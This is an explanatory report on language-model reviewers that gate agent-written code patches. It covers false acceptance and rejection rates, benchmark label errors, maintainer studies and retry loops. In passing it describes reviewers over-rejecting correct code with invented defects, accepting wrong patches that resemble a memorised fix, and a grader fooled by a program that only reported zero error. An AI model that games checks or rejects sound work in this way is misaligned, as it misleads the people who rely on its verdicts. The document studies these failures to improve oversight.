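Haiku at high effort cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium effort and rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus, but it rejected twice as many correct patches. The sample is too small to establish that the two are equally good. They caught mostly the same wrong patches, with 22 rejected by both, 7 by Opus alone and 5 by Haiku alone. A gate that rejected a patch whenever either reviewer did would have caught 34 wrong patches, missed the other 21, and falsely rejected up to 6 correct ones. In a separate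 exploratory analysis, differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in catches, while the choice of model and effort explained only 5%.

When these reviewers did reject a wrong patch, they usually identified the defect. Language models classified the reviews, and no person validated the results. According to these classifications, the reviewer named the defect that made the patch wrong in 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, and named it in part in another 23. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that is also in the official fix, and only one pointed to a defect that does not occur.

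### From error rates to merged code

Of 6,973 agent-written Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, SWE-ABS rejects 1,162, or 16.7%. At that rate, 833 of every 1,000 incoming patches are correct. Opus at medium effort would accept about 785 of the correct patches and 79 of the 167 wrong ones. This raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% without a reviewer to the 90.9% given earlier.

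High effort would raise the share only to 91.2%, and the weakest setting, Haiku at low effort, would reach 85.7%. These gains are all modest in percentage points, but in every 1,000 patches the Opus reviewer would stop 88 wrong ones, slightly more than half of all the wrong patches. It would also reject 48 correct patches, and the model calls would cost about $95. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what happens to the 48 correct patches. If an agent revises and resubmits them within minutes, they add little cost, but if each takes an engineer half an hour, they cost far more than the reviews.

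The sample is too small to estimate that number precisely. Two false rejections in 35 are compatible with a true rate of 2% to 19%, or about 13 to 155 correct patches rejected per 1,000. The false acceptance rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 60%.

The cost per extra catch also depends on the share of patches that are wrong. The $0.41 in the table comes from a sample in which 61% were wrong. If only 16.7% are wrong, far more of the extra money is spent on correct patches that a low-effort review would have accepted anyway. At that rate, assuming that correct and wrong patches cost the same to review, raising effort from low to medium costs about $1.50 per extra wrong patch caught, and raising it from medium to high costs about $8.40. Both amounts are still small compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

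### When the model remembers the official fix

SWE-bench issues come from public projects, so a model may have seen the official fixes in training. Shen and colleagues tested Opus for this by giving it only the text of each issue and asking it to write the fix. They counted how many of the official fix's changed lines Opus reproduced, leaving out any that appeared in the issue. Opus reproduced 67% of these lines, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all of them.

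Opus accepted wrong patches more often when it fully recalled the issue's fix than when it recalled the fix only in part, even though knowing the right answer could help a reviewer spot a patch that departs from it. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches with full recall and 27% with partial recall. The pattern was similar at low effort (79% and 54%) and high effort (57% and 31%).

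A second check supported the same conclusion. Instances of Claude Opus 5.5, working as coders, judged that memory of the fix was decisive or appeared in the final reasons in 107 of the 270 Opus reviews. Those reviews accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for the rest.

The researchers suggest that a reviewer that recognises an issue may compare the patch with the fix it remembers and accept it because the two look alike, without checking the code against the issue. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it, because recall was not randomly assigned and the issues that Opus remembers may differ in other ways. For example, their wrong patches could contain subtler mistakes, which would raise false acceptance whether or not the model remembered anything. The grouping is also unstable, since repeating the recall test moved 9 of the 67 issues to a different group. The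 researchers did not test Sonnet or Haiku for recall.

These rates may therefore not apply to private code, where the reviewer has no official fix to remember. If memory does cause wrong acceptances, the reviewer might do better on private code than it did on Django, but it would also lose any benefit it got from general familiarity with the framework. An experiment on new, private code would be more informative than further analysis of these 90 patches.

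### Reviewers that reject too much

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, report nearly the opposite problem. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct function with a buggy one for each task. Five models received the task description and one of the functions, and had to judge whether the code met the requirement without being able to run anything.

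The researchers tried three prompts. The first asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, and the second asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected version of the code. The table compares the first and third prompts on HumanEval.

| Model | False acceptance, verdict only | False rejection, verdict only | False acceptance, with explanation and fix | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
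|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0% | 73.2% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 17.1% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.1% |
| **Mistral Small 3.1** | 6.7% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 48.8% |

With the longer prompt, every model accepted less buggy code and rejected more correct code. The trade-off was very poor for GPT-4o, which made 4 fewer false acceptances on HumanEval but 77 more false rejections. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, or 87.9% of the correct functions. Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects. GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter, but Mistral became more lenient on HumanEval, accepting 14.6% of the buggy functions instead of 6.7%.

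Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In almost half, the reviewer claimed a general error in the logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14.1%, the reviewer added a requirement that wasn't in the task. In 13.2%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as a "less than" that should have been "less than or equal", and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so a prompt that forbids nitpicking would remove few of these errors.

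Earlier reviewers both accepted wrong code and rejected correct code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which eight models judged 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and others by the same eight models. The problems came from the CoderEval benchmark, after the researchers had discarded those whose tests a do-nothing function could pass. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, barely distinguished correct Java methods from wrong ones, accepting 82% of the former and 79% of the latter.

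These models are several generations old, so their error rates cannot be used to predict those of current reviewers. The study's follow-up tests are still useful because they help explain why later results disagree.

### Why some reviewers look lenient and others strict

The table sets the error rates from these three studies side by side.

| Study | Wrong code | What the reviewer had | False acceptance | False rejection |
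|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Agents' patches that pass ordinary tests | Issue, repository and shell | 45–78% | 6–20% |
| Jin and Chen | Short functions with known bugs | Description and function | 0–40% | 22.5–91.9% |
| Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | Model-written functions that fail tests | Description and function | 35–50% | 28–54% |

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause. Comparisons within each study are more informative.

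#### The choice of code

The best evidence that the choice of wrong code affects how strict a reviewer appears comes from Crupi and colleagues. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had accepted and used a tool to plant a bug in each. Both models then rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. By contrast, GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the wrong Java methods that models wrote while trying to produce correct code.

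Some of that apparent skill came from rejecting code merely because it was unusual. The researchers also rewrote each function without changing its behaviour, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java methods and 36% of the Python functions, although it had accepted all the originals. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. Still, GPT-4-turbo rejected far more of the planted bugs than of the harmless rewrites, so it must have detected many of the bugs.

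Unintentional mistakes are harder to catch than deliberate ones, perhaps because the code was a real attempt to meet the requirement. They also seem to get harder to catch as the agent writing the code improves. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge SWE-bench Verified patches from 35 configurations of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent. On the same tasks, the judges accepted more of the patches that failed the ordinary tests when a stronger configuration had written them. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, the average rank correlation between the agent's capability and the judges' false acceptance rate was 0.94. The evidence is observational, and the follow-up reused the same 250 issues, but it fits the idea that a strong agent's remaining mistakes are the subtle ones.

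The reviewer's position in the pipeline matters for the same reason. Most teams run their tests first, so code with an obvious bug never reaches the reviewer. Shen and colleagues used only patches that had passed tests, so their false acceptance rates are a better guide for these teams than rates measured on planted bugs.

The source of the correct code may also affect how often judges reject it. The over-correction study used only the benchmarks' reference solutions as its correct functions. In the eight-judge study, GPT-4-turbo rejected about 47% of the human-written reference methods in Java, compared with 28% of all correct methods. Crupi and colleagues suggest that code written by people looks less natural to a model. Problem difficulty could also explain the gap, since the reference solutions cover every problem, including those that no model solved.

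Label errors may exaggerate the difference between the lenient and the strict results. A language model reread the Django issues and judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue did not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Some of the false acceptances may therefore have been reasonable. In the over-correction study, a one-line description can be read in a way that the reference solution doesn't satisfy, so some of the false rejections may have been reasonable too.

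#### Running the code

A reviewer with a shell can test a suspicion before rejecting a patch. The Claude reviewers usually did. Of their 232 rejecting reviews, 216 included an input with its output, or a command with its result. By contrast, many rejections in the over-correction study were based on claims about the code that running it once would have disproved.

Whenever a model rejected a function and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen's filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed a test, the filter changed the verdict to an acceptance. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The false acceptance rate rose by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any model on any benchmark.

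These gains would probably be smaller in a real pipeline, because the reference solutions pass the benchmark's tests almost by definition, and a team has no equally reliable tests to give its reviewer. An improvement is still believable, and is consistent with a warning in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) that methods for judging a patch without running it can be less reliable and may respond to style instead of function.

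Running code is less effective at reducing false acceptances. The Claude reviewers could run any code and still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Execution helps a reviewer confirm a suspected bug, but the reviewer still has to come up with an input that triggers it.

#### The prompt

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) shows that a demanding prompt can make a reviewer better, although the over-correction study might suggest that it only makes one stricter. The reviewer compared two patches for the same issue and judged whether both would get the same test results. It could search the repository and read the tests but could not run the project's code. A plain prompt asked for an explanation and a verdict. A structured prompt made the reviewer state what each patch changes, trace every relevant test through the code, and give a counterexample if it concluded that the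 patches differ.

One of their cases shows how the structured prompt can help. Two patches for Django format a year as two digits, and one does it by calling "format". With the plain prompt, the model treated this as Python's built-in function and wrongly judged the patches equivalent. With the structured prompt, it searched for the definition and found that the same file defines a different "format", which crashes when given a number.

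On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, the structured prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs and from 78.6% to 82.9% on the rest. A longer prompt can therefore reduce both kinds of error instead of trading one for the other. In a second test, which compared 100 correct and 100 incorrect patches with the official fix, overall accuracy rose from 87% to 93%. An ordinary reviewer has no official fix to compare against, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate it would be.

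The results probably differ because of what the longer prompts require and when. Jin and Chen's prompt requires the verdict first, then an explanation and a repair only if the verdict is no. It gives the model no reason to gather evidence before answering, and much of its text is about finding and fixing faults. The structured prompt requires evidence before either verdict. It also led the model to take 2.8 times as many steps, so the extra work may explain part of the gain. Nobody has yet run the two prompts on the same patches.

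Other wording changes had little effect. Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, and GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests stayed low with all of them, although agreement can stay the same while errors shift between false acceptance and false rejection. Li randomly varied whether the judge saw the coding agent's closing message and found no detectable effect on false acceptance.

The prompt can also affect how serious a defect must be before the reviewer rejects a patch. The Claude reviewers were instructed to reject only for defects that matter, which may explain some of their false acceptances, including reviews that described the fault and passed the patch anyway. By contrast, when GPT-4o contradicted itself in the over-correction study, it usually rejected code that its own explanation supported. In both cases, changing how the model turns its observations into a verdict might help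 more than making it examine the code more closely.

#### The age of the model

A model's age does not seem to explain whether it errs toward strictness or leniency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o. With the verdict-only prompt, the two rejected the same share of correct functions on HumanEval, but on MBPP Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% and GPT-4o 35.9%. The current Claude models look far more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 did, but they also had a shell, a different prompt and a different kind of code to review. Isolating the effect of age would require testing old and new models with the same patches, tools and instructions.

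## Checks on the labels: hidden tests and maintainers' judgements

When a reviewer accepts a patch labelled incorrect, either the reviewer or the label could be wrong. Researchers usually count these cases as reviewer errors in published error rates. Several teams have checked the labels and found enough mistakes to change how lenient or strict a reviewer appears.

### Weak tests and over-strict tests

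A test-based label can be wrong in two ways. A weak test passes code that doesn't meet the request, usually because it doesn't include the input that would expose the fault. An over-strict test fails code that does meet the request, for example because it requires a function name or an error message that isn't in the issue. Adding tests can fix the first problem and worsen the second. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that running more tests covers more behaviour but doesn't confirm that the expected results are right.

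A correct patch can differ from the official fix, so comparing their text is not a reliable way to judge correctness. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developers' own, and some changed a different part of the code.

The two kinds of label error distort different error rates. The table uses the same invented reviewer as before, which accepts 40% of wrong changes and rejects 10% of correct ones, and assumes that 200 of every 1,000 changes are wrong.

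| Labels | Measured base rate | Measured false acceptance rate | Measured false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| **Weak tests pass 50 of the 200 wrong changes** | 15% | 40% | 13% |
| **Over-strict tests fail 80 of the 800 correct changes** | 28% | 54% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer accepts 72 of the 80 correct changes mislabelled as wrong, and each one counts as a false acceptance. Correct changes outnumber wrong ones four to one, so mislabelling even a tenth of the correct ones has a large effect.

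These figures assume that the tests and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same subtle faults, the reviewer will look better than it is. For example, if it accepted all 50 of the wrong changes that the weak tests passed, its measured false acceptance rate would be 30 of 150, or 20%, which is half the true rate.

### How SWE-ABS makes the tests stricter

SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request that resolved each issue. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not to distinguish every correct fix from every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens these tests in two stages.

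In the first stage, a language model reads the issue, the official fix and its tests, and writes more tests that cover unusual cases. It then looks for tests tied too closely to the official fix, such as those with hard-coded error messages, and makes them more general. Program slicing finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model writes tests for any of those lines that no existing test runs.

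A test can run a line without detecting a fault in it, so the second stage checks whether the tests can tell correct fixes from faulty ones. A model writes altered versions of the official fix that still pass the original tests. Three language models then vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the official fix. If an equivalent version fails the new tests, the model loosens them, and if a faulty version passes, the model writes a test to catch it.

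This process strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2% for an earlier method, UTBoost. Yu and colleagues then reran 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

The researchers describe all of the rejected patches as incorrect, but whether they are depends on how much of the official fix's behaviour the issue requires. In their main example, an issue asks Django's developers to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL client. The official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion, so they fail if the password is a number. The original test missed this because it tried only a text password. The fault is real, but the issue,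 as the researchers summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

According to Shen and colleagues, the SWE-ABS team also inspected all 500 tasks by hand and repaired over-strict tests in 53 of them, so the automatic loosening was evidently not enough.

### Rechecking 90 labels

Shen and colleagues used the SWE-ABS tests to label the 90 Django patches in their effort experiment, then rechecked every label. They wrote seven rules about whether the failing test checks something the issue requires and whether the patch behaves like the official fix. Language-model agents applied the rules, each of the three researchers checked 30 patches, and the first author decided on every proposed label change.

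Eleven labels changed. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail that the issue doesn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test itself was broken. Three went from correct to wrong because in each case the researchers found an untested input that the official fix handles and the patch does not.

The table shows balanced agreement under both sets of labels.

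| Model | Original labels: low, medium, high effort | Corrected labels: low, medium, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus** | 59.2%, 65.8%, 64.2% | 63.5%, 73.5%, 74.4% |
| **Sonnet** | 62.5%, 60.8%, 60.8% | 64.4%, 65.7%, 71.2% |
| **Haiku** | 56.7%, 57.5%, 63.3% | 58.1%, 58.2%, 68.8% |

Correcting the 11 labels reverses the measured effect of extra effort on Sonnet's performance. Sonnet did slightly worse at high effort than at low effort with the original labels, but almost 7 points better with the corrected ones.

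The correction improved agreement in all nine settings. Either more accurate labels or a correction biased towards the reviewers would have this effect, and the researchers already knew the reviewers' verdicts. The best-known form of this bias is *discrepant analysis*, in which researchers recheck only the cases where the reviewer and the label disagree, so labels can change only in the reviewer's favour. Shen and colleagues avoided this by rechecking all 90 labels under rules fixed in advance, and labels changed in both directions. However, the person who made the final rulings develops a review gate, and no independent rater checked those rulings.

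A bigger doubt concerns the 32 wrong patches whose failing test may check something the issue doesn't require. Claude Opus 5.5 made that judgement after the experiment, and no person has confirmed it. Among the other wrong patches, it found only 6 where the issue does require the tested behaviour and 14 where this is unclear. (The remaining three are the patches that the recheck had made wrong, which fail no test.)

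Without the 32 patches, the data no longer support either accuracy hypothesis for any of the three models: that high effort accepts fewer wrong patches than low effort, or that medium effort is about as good as high. Much of this is due to the smaller sample. For Opus, the false acceptance rate drops by 22 percentage points from low to high effort whether or not the 32 patches are included. But with only 23 wrong patches left, the 95% interval runs from a 44-point drop to a 1-point rise.

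### How far label error moves the rate

A short calculation shows how much of a measured false acceptance rate could come from bad labels. Let *e* be the share of patches labelled wrong that are really correct. Let *F* be the reviewer's true false acceptance rate, and *A* the share of correct patches that it accepts. The measured rate is then a mixture:

measured rate = (1 − e) × F + e × A

Solving for the true rate gives:

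F = (measured rate − e × A) ÷ (1 − e)

At medium effort, Opus accepted 47.3% of the patches labelled wrong and 94.3% of those labelled correct. If 20% of the "wrong" labels were mistaken, its actual false acceptance rate would be (0.473 − 0.2 × 0.943) ÷ 0.8, or about 36%. Shen and colleagues report the same corrected rate, along with 61% at low effort and 33% at high. The correction lowers the rate at medium effort by about a quarter but doesn't change the order of the three settings.

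The formula also limits how much the labels can explain. At *e* = 50%, the true rate for Opus at medium effort would be about zero, and a larger *e* would make it negative. The 32 doubtful patches are 58% of the 55, so they can't all be ordinary correct patches. If they were, Opus should have accepted about 30 of them, but it accepted only 17. Either some are wrong, or they are correct in unusual ways that lead a reviewer to reject them.

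Counting all 32 as correct anyway would lower the false acceptance rate at medium effort from 47% to 39% and raise the false rejection rate from 6% to 25%. The reviewer would still make many mistakes but would no longer look lenient.

### Audits of whole benchmarks

OpenAI reached a harsher conclusion about SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities* (February 2026). The news site The Decoder reported the main figures in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models failed. But it means that at least about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, even though people had screened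 the benchmark for this problem.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark whose issues include requirements written by people, so its hidden tests should rely less on unstated details. Even so, OpenAI's *Separating Signal from Noise in Coding Evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, as cited in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The estimate applies to the old version of SWE-bench Pro, which now has a second version.

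Zhang and colleagues did the most thorough audit themselves, on SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks for training coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each check in the tests that a fix must pass and flagged any check that might reject a correct fix. For each flagged check, a coding agent wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the official fix in the detail being checked. The check counted as faulty only if the tests rejected that fix.

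Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 1,091 (55%) had at least one such check. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. In one, the issue asks for a deprecation warning in the pandas data library without specifying the wording, but the test requires the exact official sentence.

Faulty tests were more common in the harder tasks. The researchers had a small language model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A team that tests its reviewer on "hard" tasks, meaning those that agents usually fail, may therefore get more bad labels.

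The audit also found many weak tests. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26% were wrong by a strict standard, which required both models to judge the patch incorrect and a script to show that it changed behaviour the official fix preserves. This standard misses incomplete fixes, so the true share could be higher. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without seeing the verdicts, one judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12, so some of the 26% may be correct. The figure is still close to the 19.8% from SWE-ABS, which used another method on patches from much stronger agents.

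### When the verifier is at fault

Labels from purpose-built test programs have similar problems. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to revive software that no longer runs and to rebuild engineering tools from their specifications, then graded the results with hidden programs. They eventually traced 28 discrepancies to defects in their own grading, after first blaming the model for all but one. Twenty-four of the defects caused correct work to fail, and two allowed incorrect work to pass.

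The researchers solved each case by the method that the specification prescribed and found four tolerances that this method couldn't meet. They found other defects where independent solutions agreed with each other but not with the reference. For example, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the expected ones, and the expected figures turned out to include a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In another case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference value, and the reference value was right.

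The most serious defect allowed wrong work to pass. In a fluid-dynamics task, a 134-line program could get full marks without simulating anything. It used formulas printed in the specification and reported an error measure of exactly zero, which the grader accepted without recalculating. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that relied on this task.

The ratio of 24 to 2 probably exaggerates how much more common over-strict grading is than over-lenient grading. People tend to investigate when a strong model fails unexpectedly and are less likely to look again when it passes. A team that audits only its reviewer's surprising rejections would similarly overestimate how many of the reviewer's errors are wrongful rejections.

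### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can notice problems that no test covers. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all of which are projects in SWE-bench Verified. Five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had written the pull requests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, without being told who or what had written it.

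All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's automated grader. The main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed it. To test this assumption, maintainers reviewed the 31 failures and found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This suggests that over-strict tests were rare in these projects, but with so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this rate as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and divided each agent's merge rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The average merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. With the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged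 roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers could give one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 produced only a few more mergeable changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its changes passed the tests and were rejected only for quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with quality than the Anthropic models.

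The distinction affects how an automated reviewer is scored. If a Claude reviewer in the effort experiment accepted a working but untidy patch, it would have followed its instructions, but its decision would count as a false acceptance under a maintainer's label.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the change after review. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems, so METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. The maintainers reviewed changes for old issues without their usual automated checks, and they might have recognised the official fixes. They also ignored the projects' requirements for including tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers one benchmark, and the newest model it tested is now about a year old.

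The adjustment is also uncertain, because an acceptance rate of 68% on 47 patches is compatible with a true rate from 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

### What a second rater and written rules can repair

A common way to check human labels is to have two people label the same items independently. Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If each rater calls 90% of patches correct, they will agree on 82% even if they choose at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

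κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Dautovi and Wu (2026) show in *VeeReview* what happens when κ is low. VeeReview uses rules and a language model to judge whether a pull request contains the right kind of test evidence for its changes, such as unit tests for altered logic. Dautovi and Wu committed in advance to a standard of at least 80% agreement with human labels on each of four kinds of evidence. On 25 pull requests, VeeReview's agreement with the labels was 4%, 32%, 60% and 44%.

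The two human raters also barely agreed with each other, with a κ of 0.154 against a required minimum of 0.61. For evidence about a system's overall behaviour, VeeReview agreed with one rater 8% of the time and with the other 44%. The failed test therefore shows that VeeReview disagrees with these raters, but not how often it is wrong. Discussing the disagreements produced a single set of labels but did not make them reliable, and VeeReview's developer took part in the discussions.

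In VeeReview's case, a second rater exposed the problem. But high agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, since raters can share a mistake. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude and GPT agreed well on which tasks to flag (κ = 0.80). But when two of the researchers examined 45 of the flagged checks without seeing the verdicts, both found that the check demanded an unspecified detail in only 33. Getting the same answer on every rerun doesn't prove that it is right either. The one part of VeeReview that follows a fixed rule was fully consistent across reruns, but agreed with the final human labels only 44% of the time.

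Written rules help when raters disagree because they apply different standards. Under Shen and colleagues' rules, for instance, a patch isn't wrong merely because it names a helper function differently. If the rules are set before anyone rescores the patches, nobody can adapt the rules to a preferred result. But raters can't use them to determine what an issue's author wanted if the author didn't state it in the issue.

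Sometimes it is better to repair the issue. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to faulty SWE-Gym tasks and kept the revision only if it gave away no part of the solution and the task then passed the full audit. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met this standard. On the repaired tasks, the small model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. This method works for a benchmark or for future tickets, but it would be unfair to use the revised issue to relabel a patch that an agent wrote from the original.

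For patches that already exist, a team can keep "unclear" as a label and report a range. Nine of the 55 wrong Django patches have the firmest labels. In six of them the issue requires the tested behaviour, and the other three fail on a known input. Opus at medium effort accepted two of the nine, or 22%. Adding the 14 unclear patches raises its false acceptance rate to 39%, and adding the 32 doubtful ones as well raises it to 47%, the rate for all 55. The 22% is very uncertain, because nine patches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 55%.

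## Experiments in which rejected work is revised and resubmitted

When an agent revises and resubmits a rejected change, the new version may still be wrong, and the reviewer may accept it this time. The agent may also break a change that was correct but wrongly rejected while trying to fix it.

### Trying again from scratch

In the simplest loop, called *resampling*, the agent makes a fresh attempt after each rejection and ignores the earlier ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, show that this can't make up for a reviewer that accepts wrong work. Suppose the agent solves a task with probability *r* on every attempt, and the reviewer's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

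r × (1 − false rejection rate) ÷ [r × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − r) × false acceptance rate]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Retrying makes it more likely that the reviewer eventually accepts something, but an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first.

The hypothetical reviewer described earlier has a false acceptance rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 10%. On a task that the agent solves 80% of the time, 72% of attempts are correct and accepted and 8% are wrong and accepted, so accepted answers are again 90% correct. On a task that it solves 10% of the time, 9% of attempts are correct and accepted and 36% are wrong and accepted, so accepted answers are only 20% correct.

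Retrying does lower the quality of accepted work when a queue contains both kinds of task. The table assumes 500 of each.

| Attempt | Changes submitted | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Correct share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1,000 | 405 | 220 | 65% |
| **Second** | 375 | 97 | 107 | 47% |
| **Third** | 171 | 28 | 56 | 33% |
| **All, until every task has an accepted change** | 1,736 | 550 | 450 | 55% |

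The reviewer is no worse in the second round than in the first, but a larger share of the tasks it judges are hard. After the first round, 100 easy tasks and 275 hard ones remain, so 73% of the tasks in the second round are hard. In the third round, the share rises to 88%.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real code. They generated at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval, used its ordinary tests as the reviewer, and checked the solutions' correctness with a stricter set. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts because the models solved most tasks either nearly always or nearly never. Weaker models also produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the stricter ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models are old and the tasks are short functions,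 but the argument doesn't depend on the age of the models or the length of the tasks.

### The case for a retry limit

A pipeline should stop retrying when the next attempt is likely to do more harm than good. Suppose that merging a wrong change does *C* times as much harm as merging a correct one does good, and that attempts are free. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if its correct acceptances outnumber its wrong ones by more than *C* to 1. In the example, the ratio is 1.84 on the first attempt, 0.90 on the second and 0.50 on the third. The limit should therefore be one attempt if *C* is 1, and two if *C* is 0.75. If *C* is 2, this reviewer shouldn't merge any changes from this queue on its own.

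The ratio never falls below 0.25, its value for the hard tasks alone. If a wrong change does less than a quarter as much harm as a correct change does good, a team would never stop because of this ratio, and only the cost of the attempts would limit how many it makes.

Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on their HumanEval results. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. In their theoretical model, with a penalty of ten times the reward, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every language model. The limits vary a lot, however. For some models, wrong acceptances increased only slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

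*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) criticises the usual fixed number of rounds because it wastes effort on easy inputs and may cut hard ones short. It proposes stopping when the drafts stop changing and stop improving. But with an unreliable reviewer, extra attempts at hard tasks mostly add wrong acceptances, so it may be better to cut these tasks short and give them to a person. A team can estimate its own limit on attempts by auditing accepted changes separately for each attempt number.

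### When the reviewer repeats its mistakes

Real errors are not independent, since a reviewer may misread a requirement the same way every time. The effect depends on which error it repeats.

Suppose the reviewer rejects every correct answer on 10% of tasks and none on the rest. Its false rejection rate is still 10% on average, but on the affected tasks it can accept only wrong answers. Retrying until acceptance therefore lowers the share of correct answers on the easy tasks from 90% to 82%. Liu and colleagues found such cases in their own grading programs, where the prescribed method could not meet some of the tolerances.

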